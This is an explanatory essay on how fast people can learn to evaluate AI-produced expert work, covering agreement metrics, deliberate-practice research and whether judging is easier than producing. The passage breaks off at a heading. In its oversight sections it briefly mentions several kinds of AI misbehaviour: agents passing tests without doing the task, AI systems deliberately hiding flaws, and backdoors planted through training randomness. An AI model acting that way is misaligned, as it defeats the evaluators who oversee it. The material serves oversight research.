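# How quickly people can learn to judge expert work produced by AI

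## What does it mean to be a competent judge of expert work?

In human evaluation of AI output, people read, run or otherwise inspect what an AI system has produced and decide how good it is. Researchers use these judgements to test models, and developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. Anyone who wants to use the output, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis or a solicitor with a drafted contract, also has to decide whether to rely on it. The paid part of this work is already a large business. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day.

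Judging AI output was easier when it was a short chat reply. AI systems now do long pieces of professional work, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures how long with what it calls the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time they took, and finds where it crosses 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A person judging the result of such a task has to check the equivalent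 of about a week of skilled work.

Most of those tasks can be checked automatically, because METR picks software problems with clear criteria that a program can test. A great deal of expert work has no such check, and METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. Even automatic scoring needs human reviewers, who go through the runs in which an agent may have satisfied the test without doing the task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update also included new AI evaluations that models had designed. No program could mark this work, so it had to be judged by people who know what a useful evaluation looks like. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful.

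In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk from the time of GPT-4-class models, a former OpenAI researcher described the general problem as a yes-or-no classification task in which nobody has access to the true answer. The speaker said that developers could pay people to supply answers for the time being, but that this would eventually stop working. Much of the research on what to do then is called scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. How soon paying people stops working depends partly on how good people can become at judging, and how quickly.

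### Two skills and four tasks

Domain skill is the ability to produce good work in a field, such as writing a correct proof or making a sound diagnosis. Evaluation skill is the ability to tell good work in the field from bad, whether or not one could produce it. Anyone can check whether a key opens a door without knowing how to cut keys, but judging whether the lock would keep out a burglar probably requires knowing something about picking locks. How much training evaluation skill takes therefore depends on what the evaluator has to do, and four kinds of judging task differ enough to need separate treatment.

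One kind of judging is sorting cases into predefined categories. Every case belongs in one of them, and the evaluator decides which. For example, the evaluator may decide whether a mole is benign or malignant, or whether a chatbot's reply breaks a content rule. The evaluator knows what to look for and usually sees many cases of the same type.

Applying a marking scheme, or rubric, means giving credit according to written rules made by experts. If the scheme awards one mark for the base case of an induction and two for the inductive step, the examiner does not have to work out what matters in the proof, because the expert who wrote the scheme has already done so. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a drawback of this approach in school and university examinations. A stricter scheme tends to make marks more consistent, but a candidate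 with a good answer that the scheme's writers did not foresee cannot get a high mark. Markers face the same difficulty when an AI system solves a problem by an unusual route.

To rank pieces of work, a judge only has to decide which is better. Researchers call it comparative judgement when they score work by making many such decisions about pairs. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used rankings to test AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. A ranking doesn't show whether the best piece is fit to use, since two contracts may both contain the same ruinous clause. It can also reflect surface features, such as length, layout or fluency, which anyone can see without domain skill. The *GDPval* graders often considered style and format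 as well as correctness, which was legitimate because a client would too. But the models also had recognisable habits (OpenAI's used a lot of em dashes), and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have guessed which model wrote what.

The last task is finding errors in a piece of work without being told what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A legal brief may cite a case that does not exist, or a proof may fail at line 40. Most everyday reliance on AI output involves this task. For example, a doctor reading an AI-written summary of a patient's notes has no marking scheme and no second summary to compare it with. The other tasks can also include finding errors. If a rubric gives two marks for "the reasoning contains no mistakes", the marker has to check the reasoning for mistakes.

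### What to check a judge against

To measure how well someone judges work, a researcher needs a reference standard, which is an answer or score to compare the evaluator's judgements with. Accuracy is how closely the judgements match that standard. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to get one. Sometimes the researcher can run the code or do the experiment. Sometimes a more expert person can supply the answer, at a higher price. The researcher can also add a mistake to a piece of work, called a planted error, so that the altered version is almost certainly worse than the original. But for many questions no experiment is available or acceptable, and the supply of better experts runs out as the work gets harder. Planted errors are difficult to make natural, so an evaluator who finds them may still miss the mistakes that AI systems actually make.

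The standard may also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems in theoretical physics by comparing their answers with experts' solutions. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's model Astra as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after the corrections all the disputed answers turned out to be right. Judged by the uncorrected solutions, an evaluator who accepted those answers would have seemed less competent than one who rejected them.

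Inter-rater reliability is how closely evaluators agree with one another. Studies often report it in place of accuracy because it requires no reference standard, only a second evaluator. It does not show that anyone is right: two people who accept everything they see agree perfectly and catch nothing. Low reliability, on the other hand, does put a ceiling on accuracy. Classical test theory, the oldest of the theories that Meadows and Billington set out, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E:

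X = T + E

On that model, the validity of a set of scores, meaning their correlation with what they should measure, cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. If some essay marks have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with the essays' real quality can be at most 0.7, however sensible the markers are.

### Measuring accuracy: 100 answers, 10 of them wrong

Suppose an AI system has answered 100 questions, and 90 of the answers are right and 10 are wrong according to the reference standard. Evaluator A accepts all 100. Evaluator B rejects 14, of which 6 are wrong and 8 are right.

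| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (out of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Good answers rejected (out of 90) | 0 | 8 |
| Raw agreement with the reference standard | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | about 0.43 |
| d′ | undefined | about 1.6 |

Raw agreement is the simplest measure:

Pₒ = judgements that match the reference standard ÷ all judgements

A matches on the 90 good answers, for 90% agreement. B matches on 6 wrong answers and 82 good ones, for 88%. By this measure A is the better judge, although A may not have read any of the answers. Meadows and Billington warn that when one category is rare, percentage agreement is artificially high because nearly everything falls into the other category.

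Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is the expected chance agreement. To get it, multiply the share of answers the evaluator accepts by the share that are right, multiply the share the evaluator rejects by the share that are wrong, and add the two. For A that gives 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. A's actual agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. For B it gives 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.788, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.788) ÷ (1 − 0.788), or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a negative one would mean that B did worse than chance. (Kappa is a measure of agreement between two judges. In this use the reference standard takes the place of the second judge.)

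Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of wrong answers in the batch. Suppose B still catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects about 9% of good ones. B's kappa is about 0.51 when half the answers are wrong, but about 0.10 when one in a hundred is wrong. Two studies that report kappas of 0.5 and 0.1 may therefore have tested equally able people.

The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, avoids this. Imagine that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the evaluator, that wrong answers arouse more of it on average, and that the evaluator rejects whatever passes a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for good answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, counted in standard deviations:

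d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of good answers that the evaluator rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For B, H is 6/10 and F is 8/90, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−1.35), or about 1.6. An evaluator who cannot tell good answers from wrong ones rejects both at the same rate and has a d′ of 0. The formula is undefined for A because z(0) is minus infinity, but A also rejects both at the same rate, zero.

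d′ measures how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, separately from how willing the judge is to reject answers. If B became strict enough to catch 9 of the 10 errors, with no change in d′, B would also reject about 34 good answers, and raw agreement would fall to about 65% even though B could tell answers apart as well as before. Whether the stricter threshold is wise depends on how much harm a missed error does, which differs between a hospital and a marketing department.

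B's score is based on only ten errors, though. Rejecting six of them is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval). A researcher who wants to measure this skill therefore needs many more wrong answers than an ordinary batch of good AI output contains, which is one practical reason to plant errors. These figures don't show whether B rejected the six for the right reason, so in an error hunt a careful researcher also asks the evaluator to point to the mistake.

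Agreement on rankings should also be corrected for chance. The expert graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had two equally likely verdicts, graders would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.42.

For marks on a scale, many researchers report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It doesn't measure whether an evaluator's marks are too high or too low overall. If three essays deserve 50, 60 and 70 and an evaluator gives them 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 50 the evaluator has failed two candidates who should have passed. The coefficient also depends on how much the work varies in quality, so the same marker will seem better on a varied set of scripts than on a set of similar ones. Meadows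 and Billington describe a 1992 study by Taylor in which pairs of moderators re-marked school coursework. Their correlations ran from 0.91 to 0.97 in mathematics and from 0.87 to 0.97 in English, but about 20% of the candidates in the study would have received a different grade on the re-mark. A simpler measure, which Murphy proposed in 1982, is the average number of marks by which two markings of the same script differ.

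### What "faster" means

Here, the claim that people can learn to judge work faster than they can learn to do it means that a person without the domain skill needs fewer hours of training to reach a stated accuracy on a stated judging task, tested on cases that were not in the training, than to acquire the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers reach a d′ of 1.6 at spotting faulty tax returns after 40 hours, and that learning to prepare a sound return takes 4,000. Learning to judge at that level was then a hundred times faster. If qualified accountants reach a d′ of 3 on the same returns, the newcomers are still much less accurate, and improving further may take far more than another 40 hours.

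The time it takes to judge a piece of work is different from the time it takes to learn to judge it well. In *GDPval*, the tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and each comparison took a grader a little over an hour. But the graders all came from the occupation they were judging, so these times don't show how long a newcomer would need to become as good a grader.

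## How long does it take to acquire domain skill, and how much of that is practice?

Estimating how much faster people can learn to judge work than to do it requires knowing how long they take to learn to do it. Most of the evidence comes from fields where performance is easy to compare, such as music, chess and sport, and most of the argument is about a single theory. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) proposed that people reach expert level mainly through deliberate practice, which is structured practice designed to improve performance, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. They contrasted it with play, which people do for enjoyment, and with work, where mistakes can have serious consequences and people therefore stick to methods they already trust. For example, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches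 in a three-hour baseball game, but could face several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher and use them all to work on one weakness.

### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and colleagues tested the theory on violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. The professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these took part as the "best" violinists. The researchers picked ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten more from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students would probably become teachers. The groups were similar in age and sex. On average the students had started playing at about eight, and all had played for at least ten years.

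Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they began. The researchers converted these estimates to yearly totals and added them up. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras had practised almost as much as the best students by that age, 7,336 hours by their own estimates.

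Few people can remember how much they practised when they were nine. As a partial check, the researchers had the students keep a diary for a week. Students who estimated more practice in a typical week tended to log more (a correlation of 0.74), but the estimates were about five hours a week too high. The students seem to have reported how much they aspired to practise. All three groups exaggerated by a similar amount, so the comparison between them may still be valid, but the totals are probably inflated.

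Ericsson and colleagues concluded from this study and a second one of pianists that differences in practice largely account for differences in final performance, even among the elite, and that innate talent has no important role apart from height and body size in some sports. They also used the careers of chess players, composers, scientists and others to argue that reaching international level takes at least about ten years. The ten-year claim is easier to defend than the claim about practice and talent, because nobody randomly assigned children to 3,000 or 7,000 hours of practice, and a child who improves quickly has more reason to keep practising. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test whether the most talented people practise more.

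The popular "10,000-hour rule", that 10,000 hours of practice make an expert, comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008). Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) note in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* that the best student violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours by age 20, the good ones about 7,800 and the future teachers about 4,600. But 20 is an arbitrary age, the students were still in training, and an average doesn't show the minimum practice needed.

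Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reject the 10,000-hour rule. They say there was never any evidence for a magic number, that about 25,000 hours would be more accurate for winning an international piano competition, and that Gladwell counted public performances and work as practice. The rule does partly come from Ericsson, though. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, quote his statement in *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions, which is a much higher standard than being a sound accountant.

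### How much the hours vary

*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the Berlin violin study in Cleveland with 39 students, 13 in each group. In Berlin, the interviewers may have known each student's group, and they described the study's purpose before the interview, so they could have unintentionally biased the estimates towards the theory. The Cleveland study was double-blind, so the interviewers did not know the students' groups, and the students did not know the study's purpose or that there were groups.

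| Hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, average | Cleveland, average | Cleveland, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 | 3,978–14,664 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 | 3,120–21,268 |
| Least accomplished group | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,522–10,972 |

The least accomplished group had again practised much less than the other two. But the good violinists had practised more than the best ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. One of the best had practised alone for fewer than 4,000 hours, and one of the good ones for more than 21,000. The Cleveland students may have been more advanced than the Berlin students, since they had successfully entered about eight competitions each on average, compared with about one for the Berlin students. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that practice may explain less of the difference in skill between people at that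 level.

Chess players vary just as much. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study in which Gobet and Campitelli questioned 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club. Those who had become masters had needed from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of study, alone or in groups. Ericsson and Harwell prefer to count only the solitary hours, and they think some players took longer because they had periods of playing socially without trying hard to improve. That is plausible, but the masters' solitary hours still ranged from 1,612 to 14,196, a nearly ninefold difference.

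### Practice and performance in 88 studies

Macnamara and colleagues searched for every study that measured both accumulated practice and performance, and combined the 88 they found, with 11,135 participants, in a meta-analysis. They reported the percentage of variance in performance that practice explains. Suppose you had to guess the rating of every member of a chess club. With no other information, your best guess for each member is the club's average. If you then learn how many hours each member has practised and adjust your guesses along a straight line, the average squared error falls. The percentage by which it falls is the variance explained. This equals the square of the correlation, so if practice and performance have a correlation of 0.5, practice explains 25% of the variance.

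Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the analysis, and Hambrick and colleagues give the new figures:

| Variance in performance explained by practice | 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

In the 2014 version, the figure also depended on how researchers measured practice. It was 20% when they interviewed people about their past practice and 5% when people or computers logged it as it happened. Successful people may remember practicing more than they did. But a log can hardly cover a whole career, so the studies that used one may have missed much of the practice that mattered.

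Practice explained 26% of the variance among the Cleveland violinists. Macnamara and Maitra compare this with 48% in 1993, but the older figure comes from combining the best and good violinists and comparing them with the future teachers. The Cleveland figure was calculated across all three groups. The same calculation using the 1993 test statistics gives about 38%, so the effect shrank by about 12 percentage points rather than 22.

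### What "variance explained" says about the hours a beginner needs

We can learn very little from it. Suppose four trainees learn to draft contracts and take a test with a pass mark of 60. They all start from zero and improve steadily, but at different rates.

| Trainee | Hours practised | Points gained per 100 hours | Score | Hours needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000 | 6 | 60 | 1,000 |
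| Ben | 2,000 | 4 | 80 | 1,500 |
| Carla | 3,000 | 2.7 | 80 | 2,250 |
| Dev | 4,000 | 1.5 | 60 | 4,000 |

The correlation between hours of practice and scores is exactly zero, so practice explains none of the variance in scores, even though every point came from practice and nobody could have passed with fewer than 1,000 hours.

Now suppose the trainees only have to learn to check contracts for missing clauses, and everyone gains five points an hour. Those who practice for 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours score 30, 40, 50 and 60. Practice time explains 100% of the variance in their scores, and twelve hours are enough to pass.

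The percentage describes differences between the people in a sample, while the hours needed depend on how quickly each person improves. Hambrick and colleagues make the same distinction. The critics do not deny that training is necessary, and Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe a broad consensus that expertise requires a long period of practice. If practice accounts for 26% of the differences, the other 74% reflects not only ability but also the quality of the teaching, the age at which people started and errors in measuring both practice and performance.

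### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson's main reply was that his critics had counted the wrong hours. Ericsson (2016) objected that a separate meta-analysis of sport by Macnamara and others had counted virtually any activity connected with a sport, including competitions and watching games on television. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which international-level athletes had spent eight times as many hours as state-level athletes on individual instruction with a coach, but the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television. Adding these hours together hides the difference that the theory predicts. In *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), the critics stood by their finding that practice explained 18% of the variance in sports performance, and accused Ericsson of contradictions, omissions and errors.

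Ericsson and Harwell then reanalysed the 2014 data with a stricter definition of practice. In their terms, deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets individual goals. Practising alone to improve something specific, without such a teacher, is "purposeful practice", and merely doing the activity is "naïve practice". They kept a result only if the researchers had measured reproducibly superior performance, the practice was meant to improve that performance, and people had practised alone or under individual supervision. This left 14 of the original 157 results. In these, deliberate or purposeful practice correlated at 0.54 with performance, which explains 29% of the variance.

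They also corrected for measurement error. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, as it does with essay marks. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78

The square of 0.78 is about 0.61, so on these assumptions practice explains 61% of the variance.

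The share of variance that practice explains depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.6 for people's estimates of their practice. Hambrick and colleagues point to earlier papers in which Ericsson and his co-authors put that reliability at 0.7 to 0.8 or more. With 0.8, practice explains about 46% of the variance. The lower value has some support, since Ericsson and Harwell cite a study in which people's estimates of their practice more than five years earlier did not correlate significantly from one occasion to the next. But both values are rough guesses, and the choice between them determines whether practice explains more than half of the variance, and so "largely" accounts for performance.

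The critics' complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Hambrick and colleagues show that Ericsson sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes let the performers design it themselves. He rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis, but seven of the eight results that he and Harwell later classed as deliberate practice came from those rejected studies. Deliberate practice also did not predict performance significantly better than purposeful practice (the correlations were 0.56 and 0.51), though it should if a teacher is so important. Macnamara and Maitra likewise found that practice designed by a teacher explained no more of the variation in performance than practice alone (23% against 26%). This suggests that people may be able to learn from clear goals and good feedback without a personal tutor, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to train many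 evaluators.

### Why is the figure for professions close to zero?

The figure for professions is the weakest, though it might seem the most relevant because people who judge AI output mostly judge professional work. It rests on seven results from 321 people and covers only programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance sales, not medicine, law, mathematics or scientific research. In the 2014 version, the average correlation was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.62. That implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.25, so practice might explain anywhere from none to about 6% of the variation in performance.

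Professionals do need training, but the pilots could already fly and the programmers could already program. People who have all had long training, like Ana and Dev, can differ for reasons other than how much training they had. Selection and training also make professionals more alike, which tends to reduce any correlation.

Ericsson and Harwell think the researchers measured the wrong practice. The researchers who studied referees themselves said that most of the practice had little to do with making accurate calls. No study of a profession met all three of Ericsson and Harwell's criteria. Macnamara and colleagues gave a related explanation, that deliberate practice is less well defined in professions. They also suggested that some people start a job knowing more than others, and so need less practice to reach the same level.

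People may also learn from the work itself. Hambrick and colleagues report that, in the study of insurance sellers, sales performance correlated more strongly with the number of cases a seller handled (0.37) than with current practice (0.21) or accumulated practice (0.13). This counts against the view that doing a job teaches people little, although good sellers may attract more cases.

Ability matters too. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 10,088 military personnel in 31 jobs. The correlation between scores on a general cognitive ability test and job performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 early on, then stayed about the same, even among people with much more experience. So ability can still be related to performance after people gain experience, but the study did not compare ability with deliberate practice.

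The mismatch between the practice and the performance has the most direct support of these explanations, so I would treat the effect of deliberate practice in professions as unmeasured.

### Choosing and training evaluators

The hours people need to acquire a skill vary so much that experience is a poor guide to how good any one person is. Recruiting by experience or occupation, as METR and *GDPval* did, is sensible, but an employer who wants to know whether someone can judge well should test them on work that has a reference standard.

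Experience can also stop helping. In a handbook chapter, Ericsson argues that people who already do routine work proficiently may not improve by doing more of it. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years in the job who improved their performance by between 58% and 97% in 20 weeks when they could earn a bonus for improving. Ericsson and Harwell describe older concert pianists who had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and played no better than young experts with 17,927. Much of the later practice had only maintained their skill, and some of it may have offset the effects of age. An evaluator who judges 500 AI answers without learning which verdicts were wrong is in a worse position than either group, because a pianist can at least hear a wrong note. The evaluator may get faster without becoming more accurate.

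Selection matters most when training is short. Ericsson and Harwell accept that tests of cognitive ability predict how well beginners perform, and dispute only whether they still do so among experts. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of complete or near beginners at the piano in which general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast people learned. A 40-hour course that turns newcomers into evaluators would take place entirely at this beginner stage. Even if it works for carefully chosen graduates, other recruits may need much longer. The violinists' practice hours have the same limitation, because the sample included only people who got into a conservatory and left out children who practised for years and gave up.

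Some skills take far less time to learn than the violin. Hambrick and colleagues describe an experiment in which a student with an ordinary memory for digits trained for a little over 200 hours and went from remembering 7 in a row to remembering 79. The task was very narrow, and the student could check every attempt immediately. Skills like this transfer poorly. Ericsson and colleagues note that experts remember material from their own field far better than other people do, but their memory for other material is no better than ordinary. A judging task might be just as quick to learn if it is equally narrow and trainees can check their answers.

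However, judging can be slow to learn. Ericsson and colleagues listed fields in which the best performers had more than ten years' experience, and these included evaluating livestock, reading X-rays and diagnosing disease, where the expert's job is to judge.

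## Is judging a piece of work easier than producing it?

Radiologists and livestock judges need years of experience to judge well, but many people who work on AI assume that judging is generally easier than producing. Arithmetic is the clearest case in their favour. Suppose you have to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If you divide by each prime number in turn, you need 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that works. But if someone tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

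The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Checking a factorization into two 100-digit primes by multiplying them, using the method children learn at school, takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division would take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Much better methods exist, but on an ordinary computer they still take far more work than the check. The check also takes less training, since anyone who can multiply can do it, while factoring large numbers efficiently requires studying number theory.

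The P versus NP question concerns whether gaps like this are unavoidable. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within a limit of that kind. For example, the number 83 is evidence that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike points out that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they are right, checking an answer is easier than finding one for a large class of problems.

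This would still cover only problems whose answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a delivery company claims that its route through 50 towns is under 2,000 kilometres long. Anyone can check this by adding up the distances. If the company claims that no shorter route exists, no known method can check that quickly in every case. Many professional claims are more like the second, for example that a contract contains nothing that could hurt the client, or that a program never leaks data. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do, though a particular program may still be easy to check.

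P versus NP also concerns computers that are already given an exact definition of a right answer. It has no bearing on how long a person needs to learn to recognize a sound contract.

### Leike's principle

Leike thinks the principle holds far beyond mathematics. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said the common theme of scalable oversight is that "evaluation of AI systems should be easier than generation". A second AI system can help a person evaluate the first system's work, that help should also be easier to evaluate than to produce, and so on. If the principle holds at every step, people can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not do themselves. If it fails at some step, they will approve work that only looks good, and training will reward the system for producing more of it.

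Leike's best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews of it take 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. Leike considers this agreement incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The kappa for 77% agreement, which corrects for chance, would then be only about 0.39.

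The reviewers also tend to be researchers who write such papers themselves, so the 12 hours, like the grading times in *GDPval*, don't show how long a newcomer would need to learn to judge a paper. In the same passage, Leike says that government funding agencies often have to leave decisions about research to non-experts, who have few ways of telling good research from bad and so fund a lot of low-quality work.

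Leike also gives exceptions to the principle. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very difficult to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. In both cases the producer knows something that the judge doesn't. The same would be true if an AI system deliberately hid a flaw in its work.

### Does it take one to know one?

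The main argument against the idea that judging work is easier than producing it comes from psychology. Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that in many fields, people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise when they or others have done it well. For example, people who don't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when others do.

They tested this by giving 140 students at Cornell University ten logic problems. Each problem described four cards and a rule about them, and the student had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is the A and the 4, because a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break it. The lowest-scoring quarter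 of the students solved 0.3 problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5.

Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the students a packet that took about ten minutes to read and explained how to test such rules. The other half spent the time on an unrelated task. Finally, all the students went back through their own tests and marked each answer as right or wrong.

| Own answers judged correctly, out of 10 | Trained | Untrained |
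|---|---|---|
| All students | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 9.3 | 3.5 |

Among students in the lowest quarter, those who received training lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

The students learned to judge the answers in only ten minutes, but they did so by learning how to solve the problems, as the theory predicts. The figure of 9.3 also overstates their skill as judges. Nearly all the answers in the lowest quarter were wrong, so a student who marked every answer as wrong would have scored about 9.7. Kruger and Dunning did not test whether the trained students could sort a mixed batch of right and wrong answers.

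Another of their studies is closer to an evaluator's work. It gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, those who had scored in the highest and lowest quarters estimated how many questions each of five other students had answered correctly. The strong students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. The strong students were wrong by about 1.8 marks per test and the weak students by about 3.5. The weak students were much worse judges, though they did better than guessing. Only 36 people took part in this stage, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

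### The statistical objections

Most of the later dispute is about a different claim, usually called the Dunning–Kruger effect, that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. In an earlier logic study of 45 students, the lowest quarter answered 9.6 of 20 questions correctly and thought they had answered 14.2. The top quarter answered 16.9 correctly and thought they had answered 14.0. As Scientific American notes, neither group's self-assessment is terrible. If everyone guesses about 14, low scorers will overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves, even if both are equally bad at judging their own performance.

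Kruger and Dunning replied that this could not explain why the low scorers were further off than the high scorers, or why training changed people's estimates. The critics answer the first point by saying that people generally think they are better than average, which makes a low scorer's error larger and a high scorer's smaller. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that someone who scores close to zero can hardly guess too low, and someone close to full marks can hardly guess too high. Their model, based on these limits, reproduced the usual pattern in the predictions of 665 students in Moscow taking a statistics exam. But it closely matches the strongest students' predictions only if the random errors are more than twice as large as in their main estimate (29.6 points instead of 12.7).

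Neither objection much weakens the claim about judging. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022), 151 current and former university students solved 90 visual puzzles by choosing between two solutions, and rated their confidence after each. The weaker performers were less confident than the stronger ones, and differences in insight did not explain why the weaker performers overestimated their scores. But they were worse at telling which of their answers were right. Performance on the puzzles, measured by d′, had a correlation of 0.67 with a matching measure of how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues find this unsurprising, because someone who lacks the information to find the answer also lacks the information to know whether an answer is right.

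Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths came to a similar conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021). They repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people in each. The results favoured a model in which people who score low in grammar and logic are less able to tell whether their answers are correct.

But when you judge your own answer, you usually have only the information you used to produce it, while someone else's work can contain information you didn't have. Someone who would never have found the factor 83 can still multiply it by 97 to check the answer, and a well-explained proof gives readers the idea they were missing. The argument from psychology is therefore strongest for work that comes without its own evidence, such as a diagnosis given without reasons or a ticked box on a grammar test.

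### Omissions and hidden flaws

Even when work is well explained, the judge learns only about what is in it. A list of possible causes of chest pain that leaves out a torn aorta reads just as fluently as a complete list. To notice the omission, the judge has to know what should have been there. A checklist helps only with the items its author thought of. Leike gives an example from AI research. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, which is a hidden way to trigger particular behaviour. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible has no reason to look at the random numbers, and will approve the training code.

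Long arguments are also hard to judge because every step has to hold. If a proof has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the whole proof has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being sound. Spot checks help little, because if one step is flawed, a judge who perfectly checks ten steps at random has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. By contrast, someone who reads ten pages of a hundred-page novel can form a fair view of the prose.

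The person producing the work also chooses the methods, and the judge has to understand them. A programmer can stick to simple, familiar methods, but a reviewer has to follow whatever the programmer used. Leike accepts that judging code may not be easier than writing it at all when the code is too dangerous to run. Rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

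### People who can judge but not do

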